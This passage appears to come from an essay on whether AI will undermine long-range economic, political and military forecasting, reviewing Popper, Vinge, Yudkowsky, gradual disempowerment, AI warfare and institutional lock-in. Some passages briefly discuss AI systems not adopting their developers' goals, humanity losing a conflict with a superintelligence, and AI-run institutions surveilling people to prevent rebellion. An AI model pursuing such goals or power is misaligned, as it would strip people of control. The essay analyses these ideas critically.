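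The first step is hard to dispute. Popper thought the second was convincing in itself, because knowledge people already have isn't future knowledge. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He admitted that this wasn't a proof, but he offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982), meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he inferred that no society can predict its own future knowledge either.

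One predictor might still predict another's discoveries. A fast machine could read a mathematician's notes in 2026 and work out the theorem she would have proved in 2036. But people would then have the theorem ten years early, and she would spend those years on something else, which the machine hadn't predicted.

Popper read the conclusion more narrowly than the third step suggests. He wrote that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome. His argument doesn't rule out conditional predictions, such as "if the wage share falls to 0.3, revenue will halve", which he considered the normal kind in science. Astronomers can also predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, which no modern society is. An unconditional prediction about a society, such as "the authority will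 collect 24 in 2060", is what Popper called a prophecy. A trend can't justify it, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it.

### MacIntyre on radical invention

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) using an example of Popper's. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, he describes its rim, spokes and hub, and realises that he has just invented it. Predicting an invention requires describing it, and describing a radically new concept amounts to inventing it.

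MacIntyre's argument applies only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone built a working aeroplane because a flying machine combines two familiar ideas, a bird and a machine. AGI looks more like the flying machine than the wheel, since it combines the familiar ideas of a machine and a skilled worker. The argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting that AGI will arrive, but it does rule out forecasting the method, if that needs a radically new concept, and any radically new concepts that AGI might produce.

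MacIntyre also argued from mathematics, but his conclusion doesn't follow. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether the statement is provable. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out even some of the statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. But Church ruled out a procedure that is right about every statement, and a forecaster wouldn't need one to be right about four in five of a short list of famous conjectures. Only forecasters' track records can therefore show how well they predicted AI's recent mathematical results.

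MacIntyre named other sources of unpredictability: people can't predict decisions they haven't yet made, rivals try to mislead each other, and accidents matter (William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill). He concluded that even computers able to simulate a wide range of human behaviour would face all the same limits. An AI might forecast much better than a human, but it couldn't describe a radically new concept in advance without already having that concept.

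### Forecasting many discoveries at once

A pension authority needs to know how long people will live, and an actuary can project falling death rates without knowing which new drugs will cause the fall. MacIntyre similarly thought that researchers could often explain how many discoveries a period produces, even though nobody could predict a particular one. Such research goes back to the Victorian statistician Francis Galton.

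Suppose 1,000 research projects each have a 10% chance of success, and each success adds one unit of benefit. The expected total is 100, and if the projects are independent, the standard deviation is about 9.5. In that case, the total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, even though nobody knows which projects will succeed.

Adding one project with a 10% chance of success that would be worth 1,000 units doubles the expected total to 200. But the actual total will be close to 100 if that project fails and close to 1,100 if it succeeds. Averaging no longer makes the total predictable, because one discovery outweighs all the others. AGI could plausibly be such a discovery, since it could also raise the success rate of the other 1,000 projects, which would then no longer be independent.

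Forecasters can also often identify limits on what future technology could do. As far as physicists know, no invention will let a power station turn all its heat into electricity, so a planner can rule that out for 2060 without knowing anything about the turbines in use then.

Popper's argument doesn't depend on AI. Unpredictable discoveries have kept arriving since 1957, and some long-range forecasts have survived them, so the argument alone can't show that AI makes forecasts less reliable than before. That conclusion also requires that AI will speed up the growth of knowledge or make more of history depend on that growth. Suppose a model normally stays useful for 20 years before discoveries undermine it. If discoveries came five times as fast, it would stay useful for four years. Four years is the pessimistic end of the range, because deployment may not speed up by as much.

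### Vinge's singularity

The idea that progress might outrun human understanding predates Vinge's work. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could control it.

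In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, Vinge observed that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run what-if experiments in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals, and that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. He called this a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Another version omits "old", which matters slightly because discarding old models leaves room for new ones.

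Good's loop would speed up growth, but faster growth alone isn't enough to make models fail. Vinge's stronger conclusion relies on the comparison with animals. A biologist who modelled the chicken's wild ancestor from its food supply and predators would never have predicted today's population of more than 20 billion chickens, which depends on what people eat and what farmers can sell. Minds much smarter than a chicken's caused that structural break. But chickens still need protein and catch flu, so models of nutrition and infection still work. The comparison therefore supports Vinge's conclusion for models in which somebody's decisions determine the outcome, including most models of wages, taxes and war, but supports it much less for other models.

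### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that we can sometimes predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, because anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as Kasparov, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player.

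Chess ratings put a number on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. The Elo formula includes nothing about openings or endgames, so a forecaster who has never played chess can use it.

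Predicting the winner depends on knowing that both players want to win. If Kasparov were trying to lose to a child without the child noticing, playing better would make him more certain to lose. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he knows the destination. People may not know what an advanced AI system is trying to achieve. Developers can state the goals they want, but training doesn't guarantee that a system will adopt them, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on.

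Knowing an agent's goal may not help a forecaster predict the quantity they care about. Someone who knows that Kasparov wants to win can still predict very little about how many pawns will be left on the board. The labour share, which is the share of income that goes to workers, is similarly hard to predict from goals because it is mostly a by-product of firms trying to make profits and governments trying to win elections. If AI agents pursued their owners' profits very competently, one could predict that costs would fall, but not who would receive the savings.

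The prediction is also weakest when the players are evenly matched. If their ratings are equal, the formula gives 0.5, however strong they are. The same would apply to two navies with equally capable AI systems, or to rival firms that bought their agents from the same supplier. Yudkowsky's reply therefore helps most where one very capable agent, with a known goal, faces much weaker opposition. He has used this kind of reasoning to argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, and it supports that conclusion much better than it supports any forecast of pension revenue.

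### Starting from the future

A forecaster could also assume an outcome and work backwards. *Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes this as an alternative to foresight, which covers forecasting, scenario analysis and risk assessment. The paper argues that no refinement of foresight can stop people from overlooking the preconditions of a transformation, because these look ordinary from the present. Its method is to treat a future state as already real and look for what becomes visible about the present in retrospect. The paper applies this method to power structures, the need for human labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. It argues that changes in these areas, which foresight presents as separate risks, appear in retrospect as stages of one path towards a society that no longer needs the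 people it governs.

People can overlook an assumption because it is so familiar. Everyone in public finance knows that governments collect much of their revenue from people's wages, so hardly anyone lists it as an assumption. Haavelmo gave a similar warning about influential factors that never varied in the data. An exercise that makes people notice such factors is useful.

The exercise still seems subject to the limits of foresight, because somebody has to choose which future to assume, and different choices make different parts of the present look significant. Suppose that by 2060 AI does most office work, but old people still want human carers, carers are scarce, and the wage share has risen to 0.7. Today's ageing populations and nurse shortages then look like early steps towards workers gaining power. Both stories fit the present, and the method gives no reason to prefer either. Preferring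 one requires a judgement about which future is more likely, which is itself a forecast.

The paper presents its results as knowledge about the present instead of predictions, but calling something a stage of a trajectory implies a claim about where it leads. Foresight practitioners have long used similar techniques. In a "premortem", a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has failed and writes down why. Looking back from an imagined future can reveal hypotheses that forward-looking methods miss, but forecasters then have to test them in the usual way.

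### Two objections from logic

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that stories about AGI have a more basic fault, which is that they rest on contradictions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose someone accepts both "AI will bring order" and "AI will not bring order". An "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is, so the first claim implies that AI will bring order or the moon is made of cheese. The second claim rules out AI bringing order, so the moon must be made of cheese.

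His main example is a posthumous book by Henry Kissinger, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. They call AI a key determinant of order in the world, and also an "unselectively destabilizing force". They expect that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, but that machines will kill with great precision and little uncertainty. They think humanity will either lose control of a race between many actors or come under the supremacy of a single winner.

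None of these pairs is a logical contradiction, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply. AI could destabilise the world in 2030 and determine its order by 2050. A general could be sure of hitting a building without knowing who is inside. The last pair is an "either/or", which is no more contradictory than saying that a coin will land heads or tails.

Lindsay's better argument, which underlies the logical one, is that a story covering both anarchy and hegemony is compatible with almost any outcome, so no event could count against it and planners couldn't use it. Popper made the same complaint about unfalsifiable theories. Writers on AGI can answer by giving each outcome a probability and a date and saying what would change their minds, which some do but many don't. Lindsay adds that AI companies and defence contractors profit from these stories, which is a good reason to discount their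 claims but doesn't make them false.

His own forecast is definite enough to test. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, taking AGI to mean a single system that exceeds human cognition in all areas. That is a more demanding definition than one based on economically valuable work, and nothing that happened in 2026 satisfies it. But a probability that low needs a strong argument, and his is that computers don't "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Even if that's true, a machine could replace an accountant without caring about the work.

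The rupture thesis might defeat itself in another way. The claim that AI will change the relations that forecasts depend on is itself a causal forecast, because it says what will cause what. If causal forecasts are about to become unreliable, it is unclear why we should trust this one.

The best reply relies on Haavelmo's point that some relations are more stable than others. A hydrologist who sees a widening crack in a dam can use the physics of water and concrete to conclude that a less stable relation, between rainfall and river level, is about to fail. She can then say that next month's forecasts of river levels will be wrong, because they assume a working dam. Similarly, someone can use firms' tendency to choose the cheaper of two methods to conclude that the wage share will change.

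This reply works only if some causal forecasts remain trustworthy, so nobody who uses it can also claim that AI will make all of them fail. It also limits how much one can say about life afterwards, just as the hydrologist can't predict next month's water level street by street. Vinge was fairly careful about this. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is a forecast about the run-up to the event. Sam Altman is less careful in a passage that Lindsay quotes. He writes that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from beyond which no information reaches an outside observer, but then forecasts that ideas and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

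### Whether people can still follow new knowledge

Vinge's comparison with animals would start to seem literally true if machines produced knowledge that people couldn't understand. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that pursue knowledge by themselves and change what a society knows, and which could work as scientists, historians or forecasters. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, warn that human review of the systems' work could become obsolete and that society would have to adapt to an exceptional degree as innovation sped up.

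In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for decades. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the time needed was assumed to grow essentially as n². The shortest-paths problem asks for the quickest route between every pair of n places, and the time was assumed to grow essentially as n³. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

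Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps for a list of a million numbers by about 1%, ignoring constant factors, so the practical effect is negligible. The discovery has a larger effect on what researchers can conclude about other problems. They had proved many results of the form "if 3SUM takes n² time, then this other problem does too", and had treated them as evidence that the other problems had no substantially faster solution. Those conditional results are still true, but they no longer support that conclusion, which fits Popper's distinction between conditional predictions and prophecies.

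The other result concerns the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator, a well-behaved rule that moves the points of a space with infinitely many dimensions, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, with a counterexample that proves the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

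A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It lets people rely on a proof without understanding it or trusting its author, but they still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. That is usually far easier than finding the proof.

People understood the new knowledge in both cases, and they even improved the first proof. In mathematics, then, the gap between the best machines and the best mathematicians is still much smaller than the gap between humans and animals in Vinge's comparison. This evidence is biased, though, because a laboratory is more likely to publish a result that its researchers can follow, and a five-page counterexample is about as easy to follow as a famous result could be. People may also be unable to keep up with the pace of discovery. If a specialist team needs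 two weeks to absorb each major result and machines produce ten a week, keeping up would take 20 teams, and no field has that many people to spare for each of its subfields.

Mathematics is also the field where new discoveries are easiest to check. No program can check whether a new theory of inflation or a plan for deterring an adversary is right. People have to wait for events and argue about what they mean, so an AI system could be well ahead of human economists without anyone being able to confirm it. Causal forecasts depend on this kind of knowledge, which programs can't check.

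### How AI use could erode shared knowledge

People could also lose their ability to follow new knowledge because they stop practising. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much risk an investor can bear. Someone who works at a problem learns about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge, but she ignores that benefit to others when she decides how hard to work. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes much of her reason to make the effort, so she adds less to general knowledge.

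Let X be the precision of shared knowledge, F the amount that people's efforts add in each period, and V the amount by which the world changes between periods. Then:

1 / next period's X = 1 / (X + F) + V

With V = 1 and F = 2, X settles at about 0.73. If F falls to 0.5, X settles at 0.5, and if F falls to zero, X declines towards zero because old knowledge becomes outdated and nobody replaces it. The model multiplies the value of advice about a particular case by the accuracy of general knowledge, so even perfect advice is worthless once general knowledge is gone.

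Effort also depends on X, because effort is less useful to people who know little in general. A fall in knowledge therefore reduces effort, which reduces knowledge further. This becomes a trap only if people respond strongly enough to incentives. In the model, the cost of effort e is e^α/α, so people set their effort equal to its marginal return raised to the power 1/(α − 1). The trap exists only if α is below 1.25, which makes that power greater than 4. At a power of 4, halving the return would cut effort to a sixteenth. Few doctors or engineers seem likely to respond that strongly, though students writing essays might. If α is above 1.25, there is no trap, but shared knowledge still dwindles as the AI's advice approaches perfection.

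Welfare rises at first as AI advice becomes more accurate, then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator add noise to the advice. If people's knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would suppress the advice completely until they had rebuilt that knowledge. Better pooling of what people learn always helps in the model, but with steeply diminishing returns. Once pooling is very effective, a community would have to square its pooling capacity to tolerate AI advice that is twice as precise.

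Kallel and El Louadi (2026), appraising the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the side effect on shared knowledge is real but find the case for collapse weak. Nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI, and they expect licences, legal liability and professional pride to sustain effort in many occupations. They also object that the model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds, so it can't represent new skills that people develop by working with AI. They note that Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that similar alarms about printing and the internet proved wrong. They don't think this settles the matter, because earlier tools stored or transmitted people's reasoning, while AI agents can replace it. No company wants to make its own product worse by adding noise.

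Their most important criticism is that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is true of the basic version. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let machines contribute where an objective test exists, such as formal proof checking, so shared knowledge never falls to zero. But the machine's contribution doesn't grow as AI improves, so better AI still means less shared knowledge. In the mathematics of 2026, by contrast, more capable models have contributed more. Kallel and El Louadi propose a version in which the contribution rises with the AI's accuracy, so shared knowledge can increase. That version probably fits mathematics better, while the original may fit fields in which the machine's answers can't be checked.

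In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have stopped reasoning through such problems, or they may be doing so in private chats, where it can't be counted.

In the model, forecasts can become unreliable even if AI changes no causal relation in the economy. If actuaries took each year's figures from an AI system and no longer learned why death rates change, they would be slower to notice a wrong forecast even in a stable world. A rupture would make this worse, because V, which the model holds constant, would rise in a world that AI was transforming. With V = 4 and F = 0.5, X settles at about 0.18, a quarter of its starting value.

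Another criticism is that each generation in the model makes a single choice and is then replaced by an identical generation. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability. Actuaries who trained before AI could keep teaching younger colleagues, which would at least slow the decline, though most of those now over 40 will have retired by 2060.

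## How AI could change what political and military power rests on

Even if the pension authority's actuaries could predict its revenue for 2060 exactly, they would still be assuming that the government of 2060 will spend the money on pensioners. Few actuaries would write that assumption down, because democratic governments have kept to it for generations. Many explanations of why they do so start from governments' need for people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff government offices. A ruler who neglects people too badly loses their help. If AI could provide all of that help instead, the causes of some of the best-known regularities in politics and war might disappear.

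*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in detail. It says that people influence governments and economies explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because governments and economies depend on their work. A tax office needs clerks and a coup needs soldiers, and clerks and soldiers can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people find it hard to recognise because they have never seen a society without it. Haavelmo's warning about factors that never vary applies here too. No past government could run a country with hardly any people's help, so we can't learn from history how such a government would behave.

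### Two regularities that could lose their cause

The link between taxation and representation is one example. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, traces this link to early modern Europe, where monarchs had to give up some authority to parliaments in exchange for new taxes. Rulers need money that many people hold and can make hard to collect, so they bargain with them. "Rentier states", whose governments live largely off oil or similar income, seem to show the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, while untaxed citizens take less part in politics.

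Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found its first large offshore field in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens, so it isn't a clean test.

If a government in 2060 drew most of its revenue from five AI companies, ordinary people would no longer supply the money it needed, and it might bargain with the companies instead. Carvalho (2025) expects something like this in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Income tax revenue falls as demand for welfare rises, so the government makes a deal with the AI sector, which gains a say in public spending. Rulers would still listen to whoever funded them, as they did in early modern Europe, but the familiar finding that taxation brings representation for the general public would no longer hold.

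Scholars disagree about why the link existed. Boucoyannis argues that representative institutions failed where central power was weak and social groups could bargain hard from the start. Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake* similarly argues that England became a constitutional state because its government could demand large contributions from its most privileged citizens. On this view, the danger is that governments become too weak to tax the owners of AI. Carvalho gives a reason to expect this outside the United States. An AI company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, which leaves little taxable profit in the countries where it sells.

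The two theories have different implications for a successful tax on AI companies. If representation came from bargaining with taxpayers, a government funded by such a tax would need its citizens less, but if it came from the state's power over the rich, the tax would be a good sign for democracy. Even a forecaster who knew the exact tax revenue in 2060 would have to decide which theory is right before predicting what it meant for democracy.

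Fear of unrest is another cause that AI could weaken. Carvalho draws on Acemoglu and the economist James Robinson, who argued that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite would lose 10 from a reform, and that refusing it brings a 30% chance of an uprising in which they would lose 50. The expected loss from refusing is 15, so they accept the reform. If machines kept production going during an uprising and cut the elite's loss to 20, the expected loss would be 6 and they would refuse. Surveillance could also lower the chance of an uprising. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology helped them suppress it.

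But mass unemployment could also make people angrier. If it doubled the chance of an uprising to 60%, the expected loss would be 12 and the elite would accept the reform after all. The theory shows how AI could remove a reason for concessions, but it can't predict whether anger would offset that effect.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making, and that competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with it. They don't assume that AI systems rebel or that anyone plots against the public. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that doesn't. A government that keeps human analysts and officers falls behind a rival that automates their work. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying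 and advertising for more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and giving the money to the public would not solve the problem, because people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

In the milder version of their scenario, which they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't meet their basic needs. A pension forecast might stay fairly accurate in the milder version, since there would be plenty of money to pay pensions.

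Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements and countermovements to change how people use AI. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would be hard to sustain. A country that gave up the benefits of AI would lose power to countries that didn't. Governments could overcome this serious obstacle by agreeing to restrict AI together, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that such an agreement is impossible.

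Jedlička's own proposal would make forecasting even harder. He describes a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological one. As in a bank run, the expectation can do this even if it is wrong. If enough workers came to believe that AI would soon leave them powerless, they might strike or elect a very different government years before AI had any such effect. The outcome could be better or worse than gradual disempowerment. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment seem less likely, but it supports the broader claim that the future will depart from past patterns.

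Pensioners offer a partial test of whether people need to be useful to be looked after. They do little paid work, don't serve in armies and rarely riot, yet governments pay them, partly because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, and elections and the police still depend on people who could refuse an unlawful order. The test therefore doesn't show that votes would still protect people if nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position.

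### Owners who need nobody

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, goes further than Kulveit and colleagues, but he presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention. The scenario's two main political mechanisms rely on different assumptions.

One is economic concentration, which requires the leading AI companies to have a "moat" that stops rivals from catching up cheaply. Governments competing with China would finance these companies, protect them and exempt them from regulation. The companies could then buy their suppliers. They could also wait until a customer had dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, then raise prices. They could even cut off a whole country's access to their AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

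Much of this wouldn't happen without a moat. Carvalho thought cheap and widely available AI had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind the strongest public ones, so the moat still looks narrow. But the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, and governments could create a moat by restricting who may develop AI.

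The other mechanism, the end of mutual dependence between classes, doesn't require a moat. Carvalho compares the future with feudalism, in which a lord had great power over his peasants but depended on them for food, and also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Someone who owned enough capable robots might need none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the proceeds, and the government taxes the profits, wages and purchases. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its household, there would be no transactions to tax. Carvalho adds that GDP would become meaningless as a measure of economic activity. That would be a conceptual break for any revenue formula that includes output.

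The scenario depends on very capable robots. Carvalho says AI differs from earlier machines because it automates cognitive work rather than physical work, but if AI did only office work, its owners would still need human cooks, builders and guards. The family would also need chips, metals and medicines, and if it made all of these itself, it would lose most of the gains from specialisation. Carvalho allows that owners might trade among themselves instead, but then there would again be prices and something to tax.

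His more basic point about universal basic income is much more plausible than complete self-sufficiency. The common assumption that governments would pay everyone an income if AI did all the work holds only if somebody in power has a reason to pay it. Owners who don't depend on healthy, educated workers have one less reason.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AGI could shift power towards either the government or private groups. They build on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" in which the state and society balance each other. A country could end up with a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone if AGI mainly strengthens the government, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern, if it mainly strengthens private groups. Bullock and colleagues expect these effects to come from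 AI taking over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, agencies reorganising themselves around AI systems, and citizens influencing their governments in new ways.

A theory that predicts either too much government or too little is open to Lindsay's complaint that no outcome could count against it. It becomes more useful if forecasters first ask whether governments or private groups will adopt AI faster. Governments aren't always quick. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

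### Wars that people can't follow

Military planners rely on regularities too, such as the advantage of a prepared defender. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AGI will cause an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought", probably within a decade. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain, which assumes much more capability than matching them at most paid work.

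He calls the result "phantasmal war". An AI would attack a society's ability to tell what is real, using fake videos, cyberattacks and market crashes on a scale nobody could trace or understand. Soldiers might never leave their barracks, and the losing side might never learn there had been a war. In one of his fictional scenarios, 80% of Taiwanese people suddenly stop wanting to resist reunification with China. The other 20% seem to hardly use computers or certain social media.

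The scenario illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. It requires an AI that can persuade most of a population to give up its independence almost overnight. More generally, he assumes that better thinking produces physical and social results with very little delay.

Zweibelson's advice also fits poorly with total disruption. He recommends secrecy, export controls on chips and a lead over China of at least a year or two, all of which rely on ordinary reasoning about how rivals behave. He could answer that this advice is for the years before AGI, while that reasoning still works. That answer would be consistent, but it would mean that strategic thought remains useful for the decisions governments face now.

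### What a cleverer general still couldn't do

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI's decision-making would bring a smaller military advantage than most people expect. He accepts that it could be better than people's and would certainly be faster.

Opponents can limit what an AI can predict by choosing at random. Suppose an attacker can use either of two mountain passes and the defender can hold only one. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, and no amount of intelligence improves those odds. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon points out that an AI can't anticipate a choice made by coin toss,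 at least until the order goes out. The limit lasts only as long as the defender can hide the result, because sensors might spot the defenders moving after the order, and an attacker who could then switch passes quickly enough would always get through.

The other limits Weisiger describes are physical. Modern firepower is so destructive that troops survive by spreading out and staying under cover, and attackers rarely break through a well-prepared defence. An AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Armies also develop countermeasures to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have used jamming and simple nets against drones. Because no system lasts long on such a battlefield, an army's advantage depends on how fast it can replace what it loses.

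These limits are most convincing for a months-long war between two advanced armies. They are weaker over decades, because a country that used AI to run its factories might be able to replace drones ten times as fast as its rival.

Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, because an AI could find software vulnerabilities far more effectively than people can. Even then, it would have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from networks. AI systems have become much better at hacking since he wrote in November 2025, so this exception now matters more.

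Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive as well. To disarm a nuclear rival safely, an attacker would have to destroy essentially all its weapons in an operation that nobody can test beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% brings this to about 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one weapon survives.

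This calculation treats each weapon separately, but a single cyberattack on the command system might disable many at once. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect these systems much more rigorously, and that the damage would be temporary unless a physical attack followed.

Nuclear weapons caused a structural break of the kind that people now expect from AI. Before 1945, a country without strong allies needed a large population and an advanced economy to be safe from invasion. Fearon considers nuclear-armed North Korea quite secure, though it has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. A forecaster who applied the pre-1945 relation between population and security to today's figures would expect North Korea to be unable to defend itself.

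AI could break what remains of the link between population and military strength if robots replaced both soldiers and factory workers. By Fearon's argument, though, even enormous economic growth wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or undermine trust within a society. That would break a different regularity, that only states can do harm on the largest scale.

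A causal relation can also continue to hold after the equipment people bought because of it has become obsolete. A navy ordering a submarine for 2060 may correctly expect deterrence to still work but wrongly assume that the submarine will be able to hide. In a footnote, Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior if AI made them easy to detect in the oceans.

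However, leaders may act on exaggerated fears. Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume stresses that stability depends on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly predicted that AI would give a rival unstoppable power within months might attack first, causing a war that a correct forecast would have avoided. Zweibelson writes that some governments might see a nuclear first strike as justified if they believed a rival was that close to such power.

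Weisiger also doubts that military victory would bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the government it wanted. He doesn't expect AI propaganda to change this, because he thinks no message, however well phrased, will make people act against their core interests. This limit may be less likely to hold than the physical ones. Occupying powers have usually needed local officials and police, whose refusal to cooperate helps defeat the occupation. If AI systems could do those jobs, occupiers would depend less on the people they ruled, just as Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on their own citizens.

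### Institutions that could last much longer

AI could also make part of the future easier to predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible for institutions to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Past institutions changed because leaders aged and died, subjects rebelled or foreign powers intervened. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its original goals in many places, correct copying errors and use fresh copies to check whether its working systems had drifted. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rebellion. Rulers who no longer needed human soldiers and clerks would be harder to influence or remove.

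Suppose a type of government has a 5% chance of ending each year. Its chance of surviving the 34 years from 2026 to 2060 is about 17%. If AI cut the yearly chance of ending to 0.1%, its chance of surviving would be about 97%. A forecaster who knew that such a government was already in place could confidently predict its survival.

But in 2026 nobody knows which government that would be, if any. With four equally likely candidates, even the second forecaster would have only a 0.24 probability of correctly naming the government of 2060. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a point at which notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future is greatly reduced. Forecasting would therefore become easier only after that point, while a wrong forecast would matter most just before it.

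Stable institutions could also limit the discoveries that, according to Popper, make history unpredictable. The version of *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) on the website of the research organisation Forethought discusses institutions that halt philosophical or technological progress to keep their values from drifting. Such a society might be nearly as predictable as the solar system.

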